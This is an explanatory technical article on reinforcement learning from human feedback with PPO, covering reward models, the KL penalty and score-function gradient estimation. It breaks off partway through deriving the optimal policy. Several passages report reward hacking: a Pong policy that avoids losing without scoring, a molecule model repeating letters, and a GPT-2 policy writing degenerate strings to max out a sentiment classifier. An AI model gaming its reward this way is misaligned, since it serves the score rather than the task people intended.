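# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO: the KL penalty and the gradient through sampled text

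## What the method trains, and the parts it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of text. People read two or more responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network learns from these comparisons to score any response, and the language model then trains to write responses that score well. The method suits goals that people can recognise more easily than they can define, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, which continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues found that contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. ChatGPT made the method famous later that year. Lambert's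 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces the ideas behind RLHF to economics, philosophy and optimal control, though most of the techniques it uses are ordinary machine learning.

### From logits to a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used human comparisons to train GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of them all. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and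 0.09.

A random draw with those probabilities then picks the next token. This is sampling. The program appends the token to the text, runs the network again on the longer text, and carries on until the response ends. (A setting known as temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous by dividing the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.7, the likeliest token in the example goes from 0.67 to 0.77.)

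Since each draw depends on the tokens before it, the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A response made of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Programs work with logarithms instead, because a product of hundreds of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store, and logarithms turn the product into a sum. Here the sum is −0.69 − 0.92 − 2.30 = −3.91, which is the natural logarithm of 0.02.

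In their experiments on style, Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of only 24 tokens, but there are about 10¹¹³ possible continuations of that length. Summing over them all is impossible in practice, so RLHF estimates any average over responses from samples.

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It gives the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far and the action is the next token. As Lambert notes in *Course Prereqs*, the reward is usually a single number given at the end of the response, with no indication of which tokens were responsible for it.

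### Gradients and back-propagation

The logits depend on the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The GPT-2 version in Ziegler's experiments had 774 million of them. Training a network requires a loss, a single number that is lower when the output is better. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, computes a new gradient on new data, and repeats.

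Back-propagation is the standard way to compute the gradient. A network is a long chain of simple operations, and the chain rule of calculus combines their derivatives into the derivative of the whole network. The algorithm starts at the loss and works backwards, reusing at each operation what it has already computed for the later ones, so one backward pass gives the gradient's entry for every weight. This requires each operation to have a usable derivative.

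When a model trains to predict text, every step in the calculation from the weights to the loss has a derivative. The loss at each position is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that was the second of the three tokens above, the loss is 1.41, and its derivatives with respect to the three logits are 0.67, −0.76 and 0.09. Each derivative is the token's probability, minus 1 for the token that occurred. A step of gradient descent therefore pushes the second logit up and the other two down, and back-propagation computes how to change the weights to do that.

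### The three stages

Pre-training is training of this kind on a very large body of text, and it produces a model that continues documents. RLHF usually starts from such a model and adds three stages.

Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains to predict the tokens of those responses. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. The resulting model already behaves more like an assistant. But this training requires finished responses. It can't use a judgement such as "this answer is better than that one", because the judgement gives no target token to predict at any position.

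Reward models are trained on such judgements. The reward model in InstructGPT began as a copy of a fine-tuned language model. The team removed the last layer, which produces the logits, and trained the network to output one number for a prompt and a response together. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The training set covered 33,000 prompts.

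The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for inferring strengths from pairwise contests (Elo ratings in chess rest on a similar idea). It gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the reward model's score. Scores of 2 and 1 differ by 1, and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model implies a 73% chance that a person picks the first response. The loss for a comparison is minus the log of the probability given to the choice the labeller made. If the labeller did pick the first response, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picked the other, it is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past. Everything here is differentiable, so ordinary back-propagation trains the reward model.

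The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would imply the same 73%, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1. One point of reward is therefore not the same quantity in every paper, which matters whenever someone trades reward against something else.

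The Bradley–Terry model also simplifies by assuming that one number per response can explain everybody's choices. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, point out that real preferences are sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and that different people want different things. Choices are also noisy. For InstructGPT, two labellers who compared the same responses agreed about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72% accuracy and those of other labellers with 70%, so about three comparisons in ten went against the score, even on fairly ordinary text.

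In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy trains on that score. This stage needs prompts but no human answers, and InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts. For each prompt, the policy samples a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model, computes how probable it finds the same tokens, and the algorithm deducts a penalty when the policy drifts from those probabilities. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, the method needs at least a policy and a reward model, and the penalty also requires the frozen copy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which InstructGPT used, adds a fourth network.

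| Network | What it computes | Where its weights came from in InstructGPT | Do they change during reinforcement learning? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | Probability of each next token | The supervised model | Yes |
| Reference model | Probability of the policy's tokens under the starting model | The supervised model | No |
| Reward model | One score for a whole response | A supervised model with a new last layer, then training on comparisons | No |
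| Value model (for PPO) | The reward still to come, predicted from a partial response | The reward model | Yes |

A team can repeat the last two stages by collecting comparisons of the new policy's responses, retraining the reward model and resuming training of the policy. This can be worthwhile because the reward model learned from text written by earlier models, and the further the policy moves from those models, the less reason there is to trust the reward model's scores. Ziegler and colleagues found that fresh comparisons during training mattered for summarisation but made little difference for simpler style tasks. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of responses from supervised models.

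### KL divergence and the objective

To penalise drift, one has to measure it. RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the same set of outcomes. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the reference model's. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

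Take a vocabulary of two tokens and responses one token long. The reference model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the policy has moved to 0.5 and 0.5. Then

KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is an average over samples, so a single sample can contribute a negative value. A draw of the first token contributes ln(0.5/0.9), or −0.59, and a draw of the second contributes 1.61. The log-ratio of a longer response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a program can estimate the divergence from the responses that the policy already generates.

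The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them, so that the average runs over the reference model's samples, gives 0.37 nats for the same pair. RLHF averages over the policy's samples, which is called reverse KL. This penalizes a policy much more for taking up something the reference model hardly ever wrote than for ceasing to write something. For example, a policy that drops the rarer token altogether, going from (0.9, 0.1) to (1, 0), is only 0.11 nats away from the reference model, while a policy that gives half its probability to a token the reference model would write once in a thousand times is 2.76 nats away.

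The last stage then has a one-line objective, to be made as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, x is a prompt from the training set, and y is a response that the policy samples for x. E is the average over these prompts and responses, r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the frozen reference model. The KL term is also an average over prompts. The penalty coefficient β is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence.

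The two-token example shows how β affects whether moving away from the reference model raises the objective. Let the first token score 0 and the second score 1. The reference model's average reward is 0.1, and the policy's is 0.5, at a distance of 0.51 nats. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.05 and the policy's objective is 0.45, well above the 0.1 it would have if it had stayed at the reference model. If β is 1, the objective is −0.01, which is below 0.1. Because β converts nats into units of reward, its value means little without the scale of the reward model, and a β of 0.1 can constrain the policy much more strongly in one experiment than in another.

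### Where the two terms came from

The two terms of the objective have separate histories. The learned reward comes from earlier work on robots and video games, where a reinforcement learner may need thousands of hours of experience, more than a person can score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted a reward model to the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, allowing for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, and trained the learner on the model's output. People judged less than 1% of what the learner did. With 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to specify with a hand-written reward.

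The same experiments produced an early case of a policy doing well on a learned reward but badly at the task. When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, a policy trained to play the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never to score any, which led to very long rallies. To address this, the team kept asking people for comparisons throughout training. They used no reference model and had little reason to, since the policies started from random weights and had no earlier skill to lose.

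In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) were concerned that a model could lose what it had already learned from data. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody, then used reinforcement learning to improve its tunes. The rewards came from hand-written rules of music theory, not human comparisons, and the algorithms were variants of Q-learning, an older family than PPO. But they kept a frozen copy of the original network and maximised the average reward divided by a constant c, minus the KL divergence from the copy. Multiplying this by c gives the objective above, with c in place of β.

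The original network put 63% of its notes in overlong runs of a single note. Training with the frozen copy brought that close to zero, and listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing. A network trained on the rules alone wrote melodies to which the frozen copy assigned about the same probability as random notes, while the networks trained with the copy stayed closer to the music in the data. In a second experiment, on strings of characters that encode molecules, the model collected reward by repeating the letter N or writing long chains of carbon atoms. Staying close to the frozen copy was apparently not enough to prevent this, and the team had to add rules against both.

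In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues combined a reward model fitted to human comparisons with a KL penalty towards a frozen language model, and used PPO for the training. This combination raises two questions. The first is how the reward model's score can change the policy's weights, since the score is for randomly sampled words and back-propagation cannot pass through the sampling step. The second is how the penalty affects the final model, especially when the reward model is wrong.

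## A two-token model: where the gradient from reward to policy stops

The smallest language model that shows the difficulty has a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and writes one token before it stops. Its single weight, θ, is the logit of A, and the logit of B is fixed at 0. The softmax then gives A probability p = σ(θ), where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, and gives B probability 1 − p. The reward model scores A at 1 and B at 0. There is no prompt and, for now, no KL penalty. Training should raise θ until the model nearly always writes A, and the model is small enough to check by hand how a gradient could do this.

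### From the weight to the score

At θ = 0, both tokens have probability 0.5. To draw a token, the program generates a random number u, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and outputs A if u is below p and B otherwise. The output is the token's index in the vocabulary. The reward model uses this index to look up an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside a network, and its layers turn the embedding into a score. In this example, each embedding is a single number, 1 for A and 0 for B, and the reward model returns it unchanged. Back-propagation would have to go through all of these steps in reverse.

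| Step | Value at θ = 0 | Derivative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight to logits | 0 for A, 0 for B | 1 for A's logit, 0 for B's |
| Logits to probability of A (softmax) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability to token (the draw) | A if u < 0.5, otherwise B | 0, or undefined at the jump |
| Token to embedding (lookup) | 1 for A, 0 for B | Usable, because a lookup is a matrix multiplication |
| Embedding to score (reward model) | 1 for A, 0 for B | 1 |

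Unlike the draw, the lookup has an ordinary derivative, because a program can write it as a multiplication. The program represents the token as a vector with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere, then multiplies this vector by the table of embeddings to get the right row.

The gradient stops at the draw. Suppose u is 0.3. The model writes A whenever p is above 0.3, or equivalently whenever θ is above −0.85, so it writes A whether θ is 0, 0.01 or 5. If u is 0.7, it writes B until θ reaches 0.85. For any fixed u, the token is a flat function of θ with one jump, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps, so one zero makes the whole product zero. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019), a paper on calculations that mix random and ordinary steps, adopts the convention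 that any sampling operation has a gradient of 0.

Full-sized models have the same gap at the sampling step. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) traces the path from a transformer's last layer to the logits, the sampled token, its embedding and the next position. Sampling is the only step on this path that cannot be differentiated. Attention also links positions by a path that avoids sampling.

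Yet raising θ raises the average reward. If θ goes from 0 to 0.01, p goes from 0.5 to 0.5025. Draws with u between those two values, one in 400, switch from B to A, and the rest don't change. The average reward rises by 0.0025, which gives a slope of 0.0025/0.01 = 0.25. All of that slope comes from the rare jumps, which a derivative taken at a fixed u misses. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that, for discrete samples, the average of the derivatives is zero even though the derivative of the average is not.

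One could estimate the slope by running the model at θ and at θ + 0.01 with the same u and dividing the difference in reward by 0.01. Of 400 such pairs, about 399 give 0 and one gives 100. The average is right, but the standard deviation is about 5, twenty times the slope. A larger nudge would make the estimate less noisy but also less accurate. Each weight would also need its own nudge, and a language model has hundreds of millions of weights or more.

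### What is differentiable after all

The reward model is a neural network, and every operation in it is differentiable with respect to the input embeddings. Backpropagation can therefore carry a gradient from the score to the embedding of each token in the response. The gradient stops there because sampling has already fixed which token each embedding represents.

That gradient would also be an unreliable guide to what a different token would have earned. Suppose the toy reward model returned the cube of its input. A would still score 1 and B 0, so the average reward would still be p, and its slope with respect to p would still be 1. But the derivative of the cube is 3 at A and 0 at B, which average 1.5 at p = 0.5. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, pointed this out for network units that output 0 or 1: if the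 function applied to the output is nonlinear, its average derivative need have no particular relationship to the slope of its average value. The true gradient depends only on the scores of real tokens, so two reward models that agree on every possible text would give the same true gradient even if their slopes between embeddings differed.

The other common mistake concerns the objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper behind a popular method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, write that because language is discrete, "this objective is not differentiable". The reward of a single sampled response does jump as the weights change, but the objective is an average over responses, and the average is smooth. In the two-token model it is

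J(θ) = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = σ(θ)

which has the slope p(1 − p), or 0.25 at θ = 0. For a full language model, the average reward is a sum over all responses of probability times score. Each probability is a product of softmax outputs, which are smooth in the weights, and the scores are constants. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth. The slip does no damage to the method in that paper, which avoids sampling during training, but it does suggest that there is no gradient to look for. There is one, and it's only too expensive to compute exactly.

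The number of reward model runs needed to compute the exact gradient grows exponentially with the length of the response. Wang and Bui (2026) note in *Beyond ReinMax* that the exact gradient for one discrete choice takes one evaluation of the function per option. For a one-token response from GPT-2, that means running the reward model 50,257 times, which is wasteful but possible. Two tokens take 2.5 billion runs. A 24-token response has about 10¹¹³ possibilities, and a machine that scored a billion per second would need roughly 10⁹⁶ years to score them all.

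### Turning the gradient into an average

The way round this is to rewrite the gradient as an average over responses that the policy samples, because a modest number of samples can estimate an average. The derivation is short. Write P(y) for the policy's probability of the response y, r(y) for its reward, and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the weights. The objective is

J = Σ P(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over all responses. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, so

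∇J = Σ r(y) ∇P(y)

Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* that we cannot estimate this by sampling, because the numbers ∇P(y) are not probabilities. In the two-token model they are 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. They always add up to zero, because the total probability stays at 1.

The next step uses the derivative of a logarithm. By the chain rule, ∇ log P(y) = ∇P(y) / P(y), and multiplying both sides by P(y) gives

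∇P(y) = P(y) ∇ log P(y)

Substituting this into the gradient brings the probabilities back:

∇J = Σ P(y) r(y) ∇ log P(y)

A sum of probabilities times some quantity is the average of that quantity, so

∇J = E[ r(y) ∇ log P(y) ]

where E is the average over responses sampled from the policy. To estimate the gradient, the program samples some responses, multiplies the reward of each by the gradient of its log-probability, and takes the mean. The factor P(y) never appears in the code, because likelier responses already turn up more often in the sample.

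Statisticians call ∇ log P(y) the score function, a term unrelated to the reward model's scores, so the formula is called the score-function estimator. In the two-token model, the derivative of log P is 1 − p if the token is A and −p if it is B. At θ = 0 these are 0.5 and −0.5. Multiplying by the rewards gives an estimate of 0.5 when the model draws A and 0 when it draws B, and the average is 0.25, the true slope. The formula also works at other values of p. At p = 0.1, the estimate is 0.9 when the model draws A, which happens a tenth of the time, so the average is 0.09, again equal to the true slope, p(1 − p).

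Several groups found this estimator independently in the 1960s, according to the survey *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019), and one early use was designing nuclear reactors. Williams brought it to neural networks as a family of algorithms called REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is the step size, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus a number discussed below, and the characteristic eligibility is the derivative of log P. One of the units in Williams's paper outputs 1 with probability σ(s) and 0 otherwise, where s is a weighted sum of its inputs. With a single input fixed at 1, this unit is the two-token model. Williams proved that if all weights share one step size, the average update equals that step size times the true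 gradient, although any one update may point in a different direction.

The formula contains no derivative of the reward. The reward can come from a neural network, a person typing a number or a program that checks a sum, since the estimator uses only its value. The formula does need the derivative of the policy's log-probability, which exists because, once a token has been drawn, its log-probability is a smooth function of the logits. For a longer response, the log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the gradient is too.

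Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) showed in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* how to build a substitute loss whose gradient, computed by ordinary back-propagation, is the score-function estimate. For a language model, this loss is minus the reward times the log-probability of the sampled response, with the reward and the tokens held constant. In Lambert's lecture the code takes three lines, which add up the tokens' log-probabilities, multiply the sum by a measure of how good the response was, and call the usual back-propagation routine. This is close to the pre-training loss, except that the policy wrote the text itself and each response has a weight, which can be negative. The gradient runs from the sampled tokens' log-probabilities back to the policy's parameters. The reward only multiplies this gradient, and no gradient passes from the reward through the sampling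 step.

### Noise and baselines

The estimator is right on average, but single estimates can be far off, and how far depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Scores of 11 and 10 for A and B would express the same preference as 1 and 0. The table shows the effect on the estimate at θ = 0, where both tokens are equally likely. The noise is the standard deviation of a single estimate.

| Rewards for A and B | Number subtracted | Estimate if A | Estimate if B | Average | Noise |
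| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 0 | 5.5 | −5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Adding 10 to both rewards does not change the average gradient estimate, but it makes the noise 21 times as large. The noise in a mean of N samples falls as 1/√N, so reducing it to the size of the slope now takes 441 samples instead of one.

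The cure is a baseline, a number b that the program subtracts from the reward before multiplying. With a baseline of 0.5 and the original rewards, A gives 0.5 × 0.5 and B gives −0.5 × −0.5. Both are 0.25, and a single sample is enough to get the slope exactly. The subtraction does not shift the average because the extra term is

E[ b ∇ log P(y) ] = b Σ ∇P(y) = b ∇ Σ P(y) = b ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and subtracting a baseline b from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged. This argument relies on b being the same whichever response the policy draws. If b were the reward of the sampled response, every gradient estimate would be zero and training would stop.

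A baseline can also change where training settles. With rewards of 11 for A and 10 for B and no baseline, drawing B lowers θ, because any positive reward makes the drawn token more likely. The model moves towards A on average only because A's reward is slightly larger, and a run of unlucky draws early on can take p so close to 0 that A is hardly ever drawn again. Williams described this as a kind of biased random walk, with some chance of settling on the worse output permanently. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update in this example moves towards A.

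The usual baseline is the average reward. Schulman and colleagues say that it generally reduces the variance a great deal, but it doesn't always. When the toy model has improved until p is 0.9, with rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, the true slope is 0.09. Subtracting the average reward of 0.9 gives an estimate of 0.01 for A and 0.81 for B, with a noise of 0.24. Subtracting nothing gives 0.1 and 0, with a noise of 0.03, so the average reward is a worse baseline than zero here. It is still a reliable one, because its noise would stay at 0.24 if the rewards were 11 and 10, while the noise without a baseline would rise to 3.03.

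The baseline with the least noise here is 1 − p, or 0.1, which gives 0.09 for both tokens. In general, it is an average of the reward, with each response weighted in proportion to the squared length of its ∇ log P. At p = 0.9, a draw of B has a large gradient and would add the most noise if the baseline were far from its reward, so B's reward gets more weight. Williams knew of this result in 1992, but this baseline is harder to estimate than a plain average, and in early simulations it gave only a slight gain in speed. The gain may be larger with long responses.

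### What length does to the noise

Now the response is 100 tokens long. Each token has its own logit and is independently A or B with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the first token is A and 0 otherwise. The true gradient is therefore 0.25 for the first logit and 0 for the other 99. The signal is the length of this gradient, 0.25.

With one sampled response and a baseline of 0.5, the reward minus the baseline is 0.5 or −0.5, and so is the derivative of log P for each token. For the first token the signs always agree, so the gradient estimate is exactly 0.25. For each of the other 99 they agree by chance half the time, so the estimate is 0.25 or −0.25 where it should be 0. Tokens that had no effect on the reward therefore get adjustments as large as the one for the token that determined it. The error has a length of 0.25 × √99, or about 2.5, which is ten times the signal. Averaging over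 100 responses reduces the error to about the size of the signal. Without the baseline, the error for one response would be about 3.5, and the same reduction would take about 200 responses.

Real models don't have a separate logit for each position, but sharing weights doesn't remove the problem. If one θ governed all 100 tokens, the estimate of its slope would be the sum of 0.25 from the first token and either 0.25 or −0.25 from each of the other 99. The average would still be 0.25 and the noise would still be about 2.5. *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this sum as a random walk, in which longer responses add more steps and a single reward at the end multiplies all of them. In the toy example, the number of responses that must be averaged to reduce the noise to the size of the signal is one less than the number of tokens. Schulman and colleagues likewise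 note that the estimator's variance often grows linearly with the number of sampled variables.

The noise is manageable for short texts. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 1,024 continuations of 24 tokens each for their style tasks, so by the toy arithmetic the noise would be about 15% of the signal. A response of 10,000 tokens would need about 10,000 samples just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

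The toy model exaggerates the noise, because most tokens in real text are more predictable than a coin flip. The average squared derivative of log P is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even choice but only 0.0099 when one token has probability 0.99. A model that is nearly certain of the next token therefore adds very little noise by sampling it. Most of the noise comes from uncertain choices, especially when the model draws an unlikely token. Drawing a token with probability 0.01 gives a derivative of magnitude 0.99, compared with 0.01 for the likely token.

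Li's group saw the consequences when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematical reasoning. With standard baselines, the model improved for hundreds of steps, then the gradient suddenly surged and the scores fell. They trace the surge to high variance. To reduce it, they use a least-noise baseline that changes from token to token and weights each response by the squared gradient it has accumulated so far. With 4 responses per prompt, this matched methods that used 32. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), on language models that act over many steps, also attributes growing instability over longer tasks to noise in the gradient. It identifies rare actions as a source of very large gradients.

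Some noise can be removed without any statistics. Lambert notes that a token cannot affect earlier rewards, so its multiplier need only include later ones. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end of the response, after every token. Williams found REINFORCE especially slow in that situation because it spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that happened. PPO's value model is one attempt to spread credit and blame less evenly.

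### Differentiating through the sample

There is another way to estimate the gradient of an average, and it copes much better with irrelevant parts of a sample. Suppose the policy chooses a real number x, such as the force a robot's motor applies. It draws z from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and sets

x = θ + z

All the randomness is now in z, which does not depend on θ. For a fixed z, a small increase in θ increases x by the same amount. If the reward is a smooth function of x, back-propagation can run from the reward through x to θ. This is the pathwise estimator, also called the reparameterisation trick.

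Suppose the reward is −(x − 2)², so the best action is 2. At θ = 0 the true slope is 4. The pathwise estimate is 4 − 2z, which has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The score-function estimate, the reward times z, also has a mean of 4, but its standard deviation is 9.3, or 6.5 after subtracting the average reward. The pathwise estimate is less noisy because it uses the slope of the reward at the sampled action, while the score-function estimate uses only the reward's value and recovers the slope from differences between samples.

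The difference grows with length. If the policy chose 100 real numbers, each with its own θ, and the reward depended only on the first, the derivative of the reward with respect to the other 99 would be exactly zero, so they would add no noise.

The pathwise estimator isn't always better, even where both estimators apply. Mohamed and colleagues compared them on a function with a single peak. As the peak became sharper, the pathwise estimator became noisier, while the score-function estimator could become less noisy. They concluded that neither is better in every case. The pathwise estimator also needs the derivative of the reward. A robot acting in the real world can usually observe what happened but has no formula to differentiate, so much work on continuous actions uses the score-function estimator instead. Images are easier because a generator network can turn random numbers into pixels,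 a reward model can score the picture, and every step from the score back to the generator's weights has a derivative.

In RLHF on text, the reward model can be differentiated, but the sampling step blocks the gradient. The pathwise estimator takes the derivative before averaging instead of after. For this to be valid, Schulman and colleagues require the reward to change continuously with the weights for each fixed random number. Sampling from a vocabulary breaks this condition because a token can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. There is nothing between token 17 and token 18, which may be unrelated words. In the two-token model, holding u fixed and differentiating applied the pathwise estimator to a token, and it gave 0 instead of the correct 0.25. Replacing the token with something continuous, such as a weighted mixture of token embeddings, lets the gradient through. The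 resulting estimate is usually less noisy but biased, because the reward model is then scoring something that no one could write.

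## GPT-2 in 2019: the objective with a KL penalty

The score-function estimator uses only the value of the reward, so a team can add any quantity it can compute to the reward. When Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human choices in 2019, they subtracted the KL penalty from the reward. They trained with PPO, which builds on the estimator in ways explained in the InstructGPT case. The objective has hardly changed since, and Raheja and Pochhi present it as standard in their 2026 survey.

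### Four tasks and two million episodes

The team gave GPT-2 four tasks. Two involved continuing an excerpt from a book, with labellers looking for positive, happy continuations in one task and vividly descriptive ones in the other. The other two were to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts. For the book tasks, the team first fine-tuned GPT-2 on a corpus of books with ordinary next-token training, so the reference model already wrote passable fiction. Each excerpt was 32 to 64 tokens long, and the policy added 24 more.

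Labellers from Scale AI saw four continuations of each prompt and picked the best. Showing four instead of two gives more information for each prompt a labeller reads. An earlier version asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the changing samples. The loss extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to four, with a softmax over the reward model's four scores giving the probability that a labeller picks each one. With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the first continuation has a probability of 0.61, and the loss is 0.49 if the labeller picks it. The choices were noisy, and on sentiment two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, against 25% for random picks. Two of the researchers agreed about 60% of the time.

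The policy then trained for 2 million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one sampled response. The main style models used 5,000 human choices, or one for every 400 scored responses. Nearly everything the policy learned therefore depended on how well the reward model generalized from those choices to new text.

### The modified reward

For each response, the program computed

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

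and passed R to PPO in place of the reward model's score r. Averaged over prompts and the policy's samples, R is the objective J from the first section. If the policy is a thousand times likelier than the reference model to write a given response, the log-ratio is 6.9, and a β of 0.1 takes 0.69 points off the score. A response that the policy has become less likely to write earns a small bonus.

R contains the policy's own probability, so it depends on the weights, and differentiating it adds the term −β E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ] to the gradient. This term is zero for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. A program can therefore treat the computed R as a constant and still get the right gradient on average.

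Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for varied output. It also keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, it is part of the task definition, because the labellers judged style and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The first purpose follows from splitting the logarithm in two, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) does:

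−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

H(π) is the policy's entropy, which is the negative of the average log-probability that the policy gives its own samples. It is zero for a policy that always writes the same text and grows as the policy spreads its probability over more texts. The second term is the average log-probability of the policy's samples under the reference model, so it is higher when the policy writes text that the original GPT-2 was likely to write.

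The team trained a policy without the penalty on an artificial version of the sentiment task, in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the labellers. The score was the log odds that a review was positive, so 0 meant even odds. The policy reached an average score of about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive. It wrote the same continuation for three unrelated excerpts in the paper's appendix: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

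Adding only an entropy bonus did not help. The team aimed for 30 nats of entropy, or about 1.25 per token, which is equivalent to an even choice among three or four tokens at every position. The policy still scored about 8 and wrote strings like "Love this ride instantly tightly". An entropy bonus is only the first term of the identity above, and it rewards varied nonsense as much as varied English. The second term penalizes nonsense. Suppose the reference model gives each of the 24 tokens a probability of one in a thousand, while the policy gives each a probability close to one. The log-ratio is then 24 × 6.9, or 166 nats, so at a β of 0.1 the penalty would be 16.6 points, compared with a reward of about 8.

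These samples bear on both of the other purposes of the penalty. The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its score for a string of adverbs was an extrapolation, outside the range where a reward model is valid. But the classifier was also, by construction, the exact reward that the team had set, and it measured only positivity. A perfect reward model would make the penalty unnecessary if the penalty only kept the policy within the reward model's valid range, but not if it supplies coherence that the reward leaves out. Later experiments used a known "gold" reward to measure how much the penalty protects against a flawed reward model.

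### The policy that maximises the objective

The objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), both parts fit under one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Let Z be its sum over all responses, and define

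π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

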